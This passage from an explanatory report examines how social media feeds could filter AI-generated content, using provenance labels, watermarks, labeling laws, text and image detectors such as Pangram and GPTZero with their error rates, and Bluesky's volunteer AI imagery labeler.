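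The real figures are likely to be worse, because the catch rate applies only to posts from tools that add a signal. If half the synthetic posts on LinkedIn came from tools that add none, the catch rate would fall from 67% to about 33%, and a feed that was half synthetic would be 40% synthetic after filtering. Even if platforms read every signal perfectly but one synthetic post in five carried none, the same feed would still end up about 17% synthetic.

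Both audits predate the main legal duties in the EU and California, which began in August 2026, so more files may now carry a signal.

### What an outside filter can read

Platforms are much better placed to read these signals than anyone else because they have the uploader's declaration and receive the file before their own systems recompress it.

A third-party filter can use a declaration only if the platform displays it or passes it on through an API. A browser extension can search the page for an "AI-generated" label and hide the post. Such an extension is easy to build, but if it uses only this method, it will miss any synthetic post that the platform hasn't labeled.

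C2PA is an open standard, and anyone with the original file can check its manifest. But an outsider usually gets the copy that the platform serves to viewers, and the platform may have removed its metadata.

Watermarks are even harder for a filter to use, because it normally has to check with the company that made them. In 2025, Thubron reported that only TikTok would be able to read TikTok's watermarks. The EBU reported that by the end of summer 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all had public detectors, each for its own content. OpenAI's couldn't check videos. Meta's accepted a public web address instead of a file but limited videos to 50 MB, and TikTok's was a preview that accepted videos of up to 100 MB.

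These tools suit a journalist with one suspicious image. A filter that checks 500,000 posts a day for its thousand subscribers would need to send two million requests to check each post with four companies. Many companies also offer no way to check. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 test with the human rights organization WITNESS that covered 13 companies, including Grok and Midjourney. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognized all the images from its own generator.

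California law may improve this. CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) reproduces an act, in force since September 30, that requires generator companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. The tool must accept web addresses, and other software must be able to call it, for example through an API. That is close to what an outside filter needs. However, companies may restrict access to protect their systems or prevent malicious use, and the act sets no minimum number of checks they must allow, so a filter maker couldn't count on getting two million answers a day.

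### Labeling duties in December 2026

The EU, California, India and China have labeling laws in force, but none of these laws appears to require platforms to let users filter by label. The laws should help filters indirectly, by increasing the number of files that carry a signal and, in some places, the number of platforms that read it.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output. The July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Visible labels are required only for deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated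 content* by the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC, 2026). An AI-generated cartoon cat story therefore needs a machine-readable mark but usually no label that a viewer or a browser extension could see. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to read the marks on posts they merely host.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and 82 companies have signed the part that commits them to build a detector. The amended Article 50(7), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The Commission has already confirmed the code is adequate, so common rules seem unlikely soon.

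California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. It requires generator companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold. It also requires the disclosure to state whether the system created the content or altered it, and exempts minor changes such as cropping and color correction. A filter could use this field to hide AI-generated images without hiding photographs that were edited with AI. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

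The rules that matter most for feeds take effect on January 1, 2027. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must then detect provenance data, tell users when it identifies a post as AI-generated, and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip the data from posts. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) limits these duties to data that follows widely adopted standards, so a platform could probably ignore a rival's proprietary watermark. The ban on stripping could greatly help outside filters, because an extension might then find the C2PA manifest still attached to the copy in the browser.

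Indian rules in force since February 20, 2026 require social media companies to ask users whether a post is AI-generated, check the answers with automated tools, and label synthetic posts prominently, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). Companies also may not let anyone remove the labels or the metadata. If platforms comply, the checks should catch more dishonest uploaders than users' declarations alone would. But according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), the rules cover only synthetic content that appears real and shows people or events as indistinguishable from actual ones. Much slop isn't meant to look real, so a filter that relies on these labels would leave it in the feed.

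China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, apply to generator companies, platforms and users. Generator companies must add metadata that identifies them, and the government encourages them to add watermarks too. Platforms must check for the metadata, according to a translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Users must declare the synthetic content they post, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The rules don't require platforms to run detectors on the content itself. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* attributes this to a wish to keep the platforms' costs manageable.

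The Chinese labels also come in three grades, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. A platform marks a post as confirmed AI content if it finds the metadata, as possible if only a user has reported it as AI-generated, and as suspected if other evidence points to an AI tool. It must also write the grade into the file's metadata. These grades would make a convenient filter setting. A user wary of hiding human-made posts could hide only confirmed content, and one who wants to see less slop could hide all three grades, though this would also hide more human-made posts.

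## Detectors that judge the content itself

A detector works from the content alone, so it can catch synthetic posts that carry no declaration, manifest or watermark. An outside filter can use one without the platform's help if it can access the words, pixels or sound. However, a detector gives only a probability, so a filter that relies on one will miss some synthetic posts and flag some that people made.

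### How text detectors work

Developers usually train a text detector on passages that people wrote before language models were in wide use, along with passages of similar length that several models wrote on the same subjects. Without this matching, the detector might learn to recognize topics instead of authorship. A neural network scores each passage, and the training software adjusts the network when the score is wrong. The network becomes sensitive to patterns in word choice and sentence structure. Each pattern is weak evidence by itself, so a detector needs a fair amount of text.

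Some detectors skip this training. Binoculars, an open-source detector, uses two existing language models. It measures how surprising a passage is to one model, then divides that by how surprising the other model's predictions for the passage are to the first. Machine-written text tends to be predictable to other models, so it gets a low score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compares seven detectors, uses Binoculars to flag text that scores below 0.85.

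The commercial detector Pangram splits an article into segments, gives each one a probability, and then produces an overall score and label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

To turn scores into a filter, somebody has to choose a threshold, τ. If s is the score, and a higher score means the post is more likely to be synthetic, the catch rate and false-positive rate are

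d(τ) = P(s ≥ τ | synthetic) and f(τ) = P(s ≥ τ | human-made)

Raising the threshold τ lowers both rates, so fewer people are wrongly accused but more synthetic posts get through. Two detectors that are equally good at distinguishing synthetic from human content can therefore have very different error rates if their thresholds differ. In the comparison of seven detectors, Originality.ai caught more AI text than the others but also wrongly flagged more human text. Pangram had the best overall score.

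Changing which labels count as a detection has the same effect as moving the threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only "AI" labels. When they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold.

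Some tools let readers set a detector's sensitivity. *FeedFilter*, a browser extension for LinkedIn, has low, medium and high settings and can either mark suspect posts or collapse them. It runs entirely in the browser, which protects privacy, and looks for stock phrases, bulleted lists of emoji and other clichés. But people write clichés too, and a reader can't choose a setting sensibly without knowing how many human posts each one will flag.

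### Independent tests on text

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) comes closest to testing detectors on social media posts. It ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, drawn from a benchmark that includes Reddit posts, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and on 200 texts of the same kinds generated by three recent models. Both detectors classified all 400 texts correctly.

That is impressive, but 200 human texts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. If a test of n texts finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% here. To show that the rate is at most 0.01%, the test would have needed about 30,000 human texts with no false alarms.

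Larger tests show that the error rate depends heavily on the material. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran detectors on Washington Post articles from before the GPT era. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of them, GPTZero 0.12%, and Fast-DetectGPT about 3%. Because these articles were professionally edited, they are probably a poor guide to how detectors treat hurried posts.

Ordinary web pages are harder for detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, where every flag is a false positive. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, or 0.3%. Unrelated errors would be expected to produce 5,422 shared flags, so the two detectors' mistakes seem to be unrelated. For two unrelated error rates to multiply to 0.3%, at least one must be above 5%, so at least one of the detectors would have been a bad filter on its own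 at the study's thresholds.

Requiring two detectors to agree is an obvious remedy, and *Echoes of Automation* did something similar by flagging an article only when two of its three detectors did. However, this approach misses some synthetic text. In the newspaper study, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 that it had labeled as human. GPTZero disagreed about only 10 of the human group but classed 108 of the AI group as human. A filter that required both to agree would have dropped more than a fifth of Pangram's AI flags, although some of the dropped flags may have been wrong.

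Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the detectors, which is a separate problem.

### Images, video and music

Developers train image detectors in much the same way, on photographs and generated pictures. The network learns to spot differences in texture, noise and lighting, many of them too fine for a viewer to notice. Platforms blur those details when they shrink and compress uploads, and a screenshot of a repost may have been through this several times. Developers can prepare a detector for this by compressing and cropping its training images. They also have to retrain it when new generators appear, because these may not have the same flaws as earlier ones.

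Coverage of detectors often confuses them with watermark readers. Straight Arrow's *Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags*, for example, cites the Reuters test of Meta's tool as evidence that AI detectors are flawed. That tool looks for a watermark, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier would have judged the same pictures.

An image detector can give more than a yes-or-no answer. MIT Media Lab's *Unspectacular Feed*, an experimental browser extension, analyzes photos as people upload them. It reports a confidence level, marks the regions it identifies as AI-altered, and guesses the prompts. Uploaders can correct the result, and viewers can switch on a filter. If the marked regions are accurate, such a tool could distinguish a wholly generated scene from a real photograph with a lamppost removed.

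Video detectors can examine single frames, the movement between frames, and the sound. Each additional check may catch a fake that the others missed, but it may also wrongly flag a human-made clip. Suppose a detector samples 30 frames, has a 1% false-positive rate on each, and flags the clip if any frame looks synthetic. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 26% of human-made clips. Developers avoid this by combining the scores across the clip, but the detector may then miss a short AI-generated insert in a long human-made video.

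Music detectors usually convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and look for traces that a generator leaves there. Deezer runs its own detector on uploads. A song with a human singer over a generated backing track has no obvious correct label.

The excellent results for text do not carry over to these media. To find out how a video detector would perform on TikTok, a filter maker has to test it on clips downloaded from TikTok, since it will probably do better on the generator's original files. Video performance matters because much of the slop that Kapwing and others counted is video.

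### Pangram's browser extension

Pangram launched a Chrome extension on April 24, 2026. Like other extensions, it needs no permission from the platforms. According to its Chrome store listing, it works on X, LinkedIn, Substack, Reddit and Medium, and puts a "Human", "AI-Assisted" or "AI" badge on posts as the user scrolls. A sidebar shows the percentages for the whole feed. To check a picture, the user has to right-click it.

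The extension scans only texts longer than 50 words, because shorter ones contain too little information for the model to judge. This excludes most jokes, captions and brief replies. *Social AI Feed Detector*, an extension for participants in a Rutgers University study, also sends posts to Pangram and has a similar minimum of 250 characters.

A detector that needs a minimum length of text misses synthetic posts that are shorter. Suppose half the posts in a feed are synthetic and a detector catches 98% of the synthetic posts it can analyze, with no false positives. If a fifth of the synthetic posts are too short to analyze, the overall catch rate falls to about 78%. Hiding the flagged posts would then leave a feed that is 18% synthetic, compared with 2% if the detector could analyze every post.

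In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (2026), Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, reported on 1,002,627 posts that the extension had scanned. The average AI rate was 13.8% overall and about 26% for posts of more than 250 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reproduces the share of posts on each platform that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

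| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

How much a user would gain from the extension depends on what they read. About two in five long LinkedIn posts would carry an "AI" badge. On Reddit, replies made up 72% of the scanned items, and Pangram classified 98.1% of those replies as human, so someone who mostly reads comment threads would rarely see a badge. Reddit's top-level posts had a higher AI rate, at 11.6%.

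Longer posts had higher AI rates on every platform except Substack. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* offers the sensible explanation that few people bother to generate a reply of a few words. But the detector may also miss more AI text in short posts, and the report cannot separate the two effects because its AI rates come from that same detector.

The reported share also depends on the detector's errors. If q is the share of posts flagged, the true synthetic share is

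p = (q − f) / (d − f)

With a flagged share (q) of 13.8%, the true share would be about 17% if the detector caught only 80% of AI posts and had a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It would be about 13% if the detector caught every AI post but had a false-positive rate of 1%. Errors of this size therefore wouldn't change the overall figure much, but a 1% false-positive rate would matter much more for Reddit replies, where the flagged share is so small.

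The sample is harder to correct for, because it covers only people who installed the extension and agreed to share their data. Spero told 404 Media that the result is probably a lower bound, because these people dislike AI posts and are more likely to block or mute those who write them. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

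A similar extension from GPTZero produced a figure close to Pangram's for LinkedIn. It flagged 42% of the LinkedIn posts it had scanned since mid-July, and over 18% of 43 million posts across all platforms, according to Cui's *Scrolling through ghosts* (2026). LinkedIn's share appears to have risen quickly, from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to GPTZero data reported in Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). The agreement between two companies' detectors makes Pangram's figure more credible, although both companies sell detection and both samples come from people who wanted a detector.

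Originality.ai's estimate was higher, with 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts classed as likely AI in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The difference may come from Originality.ai's sample of 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles, or from its detector's tendency to over-flag.

### Substack's scan button

On July 21, 2026, the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its app and website. Chief executive Chris Best announced the feature in *Against Claudefishing* (2026). He uses "Claudefishing" to mean misleading readers into giving their attention to text with no human thought behind it. Readers can open a menu on a post, note or comment and request a scan, which estimates how much of the text came from AI. The scan works on texts of more than 100 words published since the launch, and only the reader who requests it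 sees the result.

This informs readers but doesn't filter posts for them. Someone who wants to avoid AI text has to open and scan each post, and could have read much of it in that time. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the scans don't affect which posts people discover on the platform (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*). Best wrote that Substack was considering letting readers set preferences for its recommendations, but in July this was only an idea.

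Writers on Substack can scan drafts before publishing, report and remove scans they think are mistaken, or disable detection on a post. These protections make sense while a scan only informs curious readers. If Substack built a filter on the same system, a slop producer could disable detection to avoid it. The filter would then have to treat posts that can't be scanned as suspect, which would penalize honest writers who opted out on principle.

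### False positives at the scale of a feed

Pangram estimates its false-positive rate at 0.01%, or one in 10,000, though PPC Land notes that this is the company's own figure. A 2025 study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute found almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). But many social media posts are short, and across a platform, even a small increase in the false-positive rate would wrongly flag many more human-written posts.

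| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged per million human-written posts | A reader who sees 500 human-written posts a day | A writer who posts once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | one error every 20 days | one flag in 27 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 errors a day | 3 or 4 flags a year |
| 5% | 50,000 | 25 errors a day | 18 flags a year |

If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human-written posts, a platform could plausibly have people review every disputed flag. At 5%, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million such posts, giving their writers reason to complain, and readers would soon distrust the filter.

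Pangram's data on Reddit replies make the 5% row unlikely for at least one kind of social media text. The detector classed only 1.9% of those replies as anything other than human. If people wrote every reply, the false-positive rate was 1.9%, and if some of the flags were correct, it was lower. But the data can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 1%. At 1%, people would have written about half of the flagged replies.

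The table also assumes that errors fall on writers at random. But a detector may repeatedly flag someone whose normal style resembles a model's. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI on Substack, told 404 Media about a concern that detectors falsely flag non-native English speakers and neurodivergent writers. If so, a low average rate of false flags could hide a high rate for these groups.

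Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, argued in a video about Substack's feature that a single false accusation can do nearly permanent damage to a writer's reputation. Substack's writers can contest a scan, but a badge in a reader's browser is harder to contest because the writer can't see it.

### AI-assisted writing and translation

The error rates above are calculated as if every text were either human-written or AI-generated, but a lot of writing now falls in between. 404 Media describes Pangram's "AI-assisted" category as text that a model drafted, edited or rewrote, with some human elements. That could include a person's own writing after a model tidied up the grammar, or a generated essay in which someone changed a few words.

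*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, which no modern language model could have written. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after editing were 80% and 49%.

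A detector that flags these texts has correctly found traces of AI. But if synthetic media means media that is wholly or mostly AI-generated, a lightly edited human abstract is human work, and a filter that hides it makes a mistake. Suppose one human author in ten has a model polish their posts, and a detector flags 64% of the polished ones. It would flag 64,000 posts per million human posts, compared with 100 from ordinary errors at Pangram's stated rate. How a filter treats assisted writing could matter far more than the detector's stated accuracy.

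The test used a single cutoff on each detector's score, and a filter could do better by treating mixed text separately. Pangram's extension has an "AI-Assisted" badge, and GPTZero's has separate labels for "AI Polished" and "Mixed" text, according to GPTZero's *We're Launching AI Vision to Catch AI-Generated Content Across Social Platforms*. But in the admissions study, false positives rose when "mixed" labels counted as AI use, so these intermediate labels are weaker evidence than a plain "AI" label.

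Translations are even harder to judge. When a model translates someone's Portuguese essay into English, it produces every English word, but the argument and examples are the author's. A detector given only the English version can't detect that the original exists. Hiding such essays would cut readers off from people who don't write in their language.

Writers disagree about whether help from AI should count against them. McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*, quotes Monica Herbet, who uses AI but supplies the memories, opinions and final judgment: "The presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human." Spero sees less reason to read a newsletter that its author hasn't bothered to write. Best says a reader might welcome an analysis written with a lot of AI help and still want replies only from people. A filter could accommodate all three views if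 it let users choose different rules for different kinds of post. Pangram's badges record only the likely origin of the words, so they can't show how much thought went into a post.

### Labeling or hiding

The uncertainty about mixed text is a good argument for labeling posts rather than hiding them. When a detector wrongly labels a post, the reader can still look at it and disagree, which they can't do if the post is hidden. Labels also suit people who object to AI in some settings but not others.

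Labels can affect how people read, though. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that using a detector on LinkedIn was like wearing "magic glasses". He said it saves time because he doesn't open flagged posts, so the label already works as a filter for him. Watkins describes a worse experience in *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*. After a week with Pangram's extension, Watkins was looking at the labels instead of reading and interacting with posts.

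A reporter at 404 Media who used the extension for nearly two months found that its verdicts largely matched what they already suspected. The reporter had previously written about the mental effort of constantly guessing whether a text was AI-generated, and a reliable label could spare readers some of that effort. But these are the impressions of three people who had all chosen to install a detector, so we can't tell from them whether labels make most readers more trusting of unlabeled posts or more suspicious of everyone.

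Labeled posts still take up space, which is an argument for hiding them instead. On LinkedIn, a reader who dislikes AI text would have to scroll past about two in every five long posts, and each label would remind them of what they wanted to avoid. Hiding may also be kinder to a writer whose post the detector wrongly flags. The writer loses a reader, but that reader doesn't see a label saying the writer used AI.

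A filter can reduce the risk of hiding human-written posts by mistake if it judges accounts instead of single posts. *Litmus*, another browser extension, records how often each author's posts look AI-generated. It hides authors who cross a threshold the user sets, for example 80% after at least five posts. The user can reverse the decision or put an author on an allowlist. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts at random, it would flag at least four of an author's first five posts only about 3 times in 100,000.

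This protection largely disappears when the detector's errors depend on a person's style. If the detector flags half of a particular human author's posts, the same rule has nearly a one-in-five chance of hiding that author by the fifth post. It would be safer to collapse such authors' posts behind a short notice, so that a reader who knows the person can open them and add the author to the allowlist.

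## Volunteer labeling services on Bluesky

Browser extensions don't work inside phone apps, but Bluesky's own app acts on labels from outside services. Volunteers run one such service to label AI-generated images, so Bluesky is a good place to see how well a third-party filter works when the platform cooperates.

### The path of a label

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open technical rules that let different organizations operate different parts of one network. When Bluesky opened labeling to outsiders in March 2024, it described the process roughly as follows.

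1. Someone publishes a post. The server that hosts their account stores it, and a relay copies it into a public stream of everything on the network, known as the firehose.
2. A labeler's software picks the post out of the stream, or a user reports it to the labeler.
3. The labeler issues a label. This is a short signed record that names the labeler, the post or account, the kind of label and the time.
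4. Bluesky's index of the network, called the AppView, collects the label, usually within a minute according to the developer @quilling.dev, in *AT-Proto Label Services*.
5. When a subscriber opens the app, it tells the AppView which labelers that person has chosen. The AppView sends back posts with those services' labels attached.
6. The app hides the post, shows a warning or ignores the label, depending on the subscriber's settings.

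According to the AT Protocol's current official guide, *Labels*, the "hide" setting removes a post from feeds and listings. The "warn" setting leaves the post in place but covers it or adds a notice, depending on how the labeler defined the label. The labeler chooses the initial setting, and the subscriber can change it. No setting ranks a post lower, but a custom feed can use labels when ranking posts.

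*Labels and moderation*, an older Bluesky guide, explains that a label's effect also depends on what the labeler attaches it to. A label on a post affects that post, and a label on an account affects everything the account publishes. A label on a profile can blur the profile picture but never hides posts.

### Compulsory and optional labels

The official Bluesky app always applies the company's own moderation labels. Users can adjust many of them, such as those for nudity or rudeness, but they can't switch off the general labels that moderators use to hide a post or put a warning on it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the company's moderation, describes separate labelers that Bluesky runs to comply with national law in Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. These labelers apply to anyone who connects from those countries,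 and they had issued only 115 labels in the study's data. Users who object to the compulsory labels can use a different app on the same network.

All third-party labelers are optional. Users have to find a labeler's profile and subscribe to it, and the AppView returns labels from up to 20 services at a time, according to mackuba's *Bluesky label scanner*. The older guide gave a limit of ten services, including Bluesky's own.

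None of the standard labels covers AI-generated content, so users who don't subscribe to a labeling service get no filtering based on whether a post is AI-generated. The older guide describes self-labels for sexual or graphic posts but none for AI, so users who want to disclose that a picture is AI-generated have to say so in the text or add a hashtag. Bluesky was wary of adding more self-labels because of the "aggressive policing culture" that can form around them.

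### The AI Imagery Labeler

The artist Davis, who drew Bluesky's official welcome comic, created the AI Imagery Labeler, and volunteers maintain it. Davis explains in Ohi's *Labelers*, a guide for Bluesky users, that a program labels public posts that use hashtags related to AI imagery, and that a team of moderators decides whether to label posts that users report.

Subscribers can choose separate settings for five labels. Two apply to posts ("AI Imagery" and "AI Modified"), two apply to users, depending on whether they post AI imagery occasionally or frequently, and one covers profile pictures and banners. Someone who doesn't mind retouched photographs can ignore "AI Modified" and still hide wholly generated pictures. Hiding accounts that frequently post AI imagery also removes their jokes, news links and any pictures they drew themselves.

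According to its handbook, the AI Imagery Labeler covers pictures and other visuals that an AI or machine learning system has made or changed. This is broader than synthetic media because it includes human-made pictures that a model has altered. It excludes AI-written text and "generative art" that an artist makes using mathematical rules without a neural network. The handbook also describes the images as "more correctly" the work of generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Read literally, this would exclude images from most current generators, but the rest of the definition makes it clear that the volunteers mean AI images in general.

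The label implies no judgment of a picture's quality, so subscribers can't use it to hide only slop.

The volunteers judge reported images by eye. They train themselves to recognize the typical characteristics of AI images, and they wrote in their handbook that they were not using detection software "for now". Judging by eye will get harder as generators stop producing merged bodies and misspelled signs. The volunteers also stay anonymous, and explanations of their decisions refer to them only as "Moderator 1" or "Moderator 2". This presumably protects them from angry posters, but an artist who disputes a label can't find out who made the decision or how much that person knows about illustration.

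### What hashtags and reports miss

An AI hashtag has the same weaknesses as the uploader's declaration on TikTok, and no rule requires it. People who add one are usually proud of their AI pictures or want other enthusiasts to find them. The program also misses hashtags that aren't on its list, perhaps because they are new or in another language.

Hashtags can cause false positives too, because they often describe a post's subject. An illustrator might post their own drawing under an AI-art hashtag in protest, and a program that reads only hashtags would label it as AI imagery.

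Reports can fill some of these gaps, but Bluesky users send them to labelers they already subscribe to. One of a labeler's few subscribers therefore has to see the picture, suspect it and report it. The label then helps only people who see the post later.

The labeler's catch rate is unknown, but Singh and colleagues' audit of Bluesky's own labeling service suggests that reports catch very little. The researchers judged 27 of 1,000 random posts from 2025 to be harmful. Ten were of kinds that Bluesky's software labels automatically, and it had labeled six of them. The other 17 were of kinds that moderators label by hand, mostly after a report, and they had labeled none.

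With zero catches out of 17, the true catch rate could be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence. Even that rate would only reduce the synthetic share of a feed from 10% to 8.5%. The volunteers may do better with AI images, because hashtags catch some posts automatically and they can label whole accounts.

### Popularity and private subscriptions

Leonhard Balduf and colleagues measured the labeling system in 2024, a couple of months after it opened. Of 62 announced labelers, only 36 had issued any labels. The AI Imagery Labeler, one of the more active, had issued 56,517 labels, had 546 likes and ranked fourth among community labelers.

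It has since become much more popular. In mid-2025, BskyInfo's *The Most Comprehensive Bluesky Tools Directory* listed it second among the top labelers, with a count of 13,830. The count has no stated unit but is most probably of likes. If so, the labeler's likes grew about 25-fold while Bluesky's user base grew about sevenfold, from 5.5 million to nearly 40 million. The most popular labeler, with a count of 30,923, assigns its followers a character class from role-playing games. Turner calls its first place "somewhat telling" in *How to use Bluesky Labellers*.

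The 13,830 likes amount to about one for every 2,900 Bluesky users. Likes are a poor measure of subscriptions, since people can subscribe to a labeler without liking it or like it without subscribing. Subscriptions are private, and only the operators of the user's host server and of the AppView can work out which labelers a user subscribes to. There is good reason to keep them private, because a list of subscribers to a labeler that protects a vulnerable group could help people who want to harass that group.

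But privacy also prevents outsiders from knowing how many people filter AI images on Bluesky, how many chose "hide" over "warn", or how many stopped after a week. Bluesky could publish totals without naming anyone. Unless the labeler has hundreds of times as many subscribers as likes, it can't noticeably change the average amount of synthetic media that Bluesky users see, however accurate it is.

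### The daily limit on labels

A popular labeler would also have to keep up with the network. According to @quilling.dev, the AppView accepts at most 5 labels a second, 5,000 an hour and 50,000 a day from a third-party labeler, but Bluesky's own moderation labeler is exempt. Bluesky's official *Rate Limits* page gives no limit for labels, so these figures rest on one developer's note. The page also warns that all its limits may change.

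Bluesky carried about 26.5 million posts in April 2024, or roughly 880,000 a day. Singh and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from the firehose between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day.

| Period | Posts per day | Share of posts that 50,000 labels could cover |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 880,000 | 5.7% |
| March–December 2025 | 3.7 million | 1.3% |

The labeling limit rules out a service that labels every post as "AI" or "human". A service that labels only synthetic posts would hit the limit only if they made up more than 1.3% of all posts on Bluesky. That could easily happen, but labeling whole accounts would require far fewer labels. If a slop account posts 50 pictures a day, one label on the account replaces 50 labels on individual posts.

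The limit also looks generous compared with the number of labels that services have issued. All the labels that the AI Imagery Labeler had issued by the time of the 2024 measurement would nearly fit into one day's allowance. Bluesky's own service, which has paid staff and automation, applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, or about 50,300 a day, almost exactly the daily limit for a third party.

Volunteers' time will run out much sooner. If a moderator needs 30 seconds to judge a picture, issuing 50,000 labels takes 417 hours, or 52 people each working an eight-hour day. Moderators would also spend time on pictures that turn out to be human-made. Outside money has been scarce too. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* (2024) offered $500 per labeler from a total of $10,000, enough for 20 services, and the company had stopped taking applications by 2025.

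### What two studies imply for automation

Bluesky's own labeling service can label images without a person checking each one. According to Singh and colleagues, it sends every picture to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns 128 scores for things such as nudity or blood. Published rules then turn 16 of those scores into labels. A self-harm score of at least 0.96, for example, triggers the self-harm label. The median delay between post and label was 5.5 seconds for "porn" but 8.4 days for "rude", which people apply by hand. A label that arrives after a week is useless for filtering, because almost everyone who would see the post has already seen it.

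The faster labels were no less accurate. The researchers agreed with 90% of the labels in the automated categories and 76% of those in the manual ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the moderators, because their categories are more subjective and they may have seen whole conversations where the researchers saw single posts.

The software's weakness was missing harmful posts. The researchers took 336 labeled images, found the most similar unlabeled image for each, and ran Bluesky's published rules on these lookalikes. They identified 36 harmful posts that both Bluesky and the rules had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score fell somewhat below the threshold, and in the other 14, Hive had given a high score to something for which Bluesky had no rule. An AI-image labeler with the same design would probably similarly miss borderline images and the output of generators that its detector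 was not trained on.

The labeling service would also have to pay for the classifier. Hive limits ordinary developers to 100 requests a day, which would cover a tiny fraction of the pictures on Bluesky, so the volunteers would need a commercial contract or a detector they could run themselves.

For text, running the model yourself is already practical. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven language models Bluesky's definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts and asked for a yes or no on each post. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and each was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On posts where the human judges all agreed, the open models caught 81% to 97% of the violations and cleared 91% to 100% of the acceptable posts. The four commercial models did about as well; they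 caught 72% to 98% and cleared 93% to 99%.

A volunteer could therefore describe an unwanted kind of post in plain English and have a model running at home look for it, without paying for each post or sending anyone's words to a company. However, the study covered only English posts that weren't replies and had no pictures, links or mentions, which made up about one in 15 posts in the researchers' sample. Sorting the whole firehose would be much harder, because even if a model cleared 99% of acceptable posts, up to 37,000 of its 50,000 daily labels would be false alarms.

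The results also apply better to judging a post's quality than to identifying its origin. A model can recognize a rude post from its words, and it could perhaps recognize engagement bait or an absurd miracle story the same way. The study didn't test whether a model can detect that a story was written by AI. Models run at home might therefore help most with labeling slop, which the AI Imagery Labeler doesn't do.

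The most practical way to label AI images is probably to have a detector flag suspicious pictures, have volunteers check those from accounts that keep appearing, and then label the accounts. This would take far fewer labels and hours than judging every picture, and a person would look at the evidence before someone's entire output is hidden.

### Wrong labels and appeals

The AT Protocol makes labeling errors easy to undo. A labeler can cancel a label by issuing a second one that overrides it, and can also give a label an expiry date. But somebody has to notice the error first. People see labels only from services they subscribe to, so an artist whose drawings carry an "AI Imagery" label may not know why fewer people see them. The artist can check with Mackuba's label scanner, which shows the labels that all known labelers have put on a post or profile.

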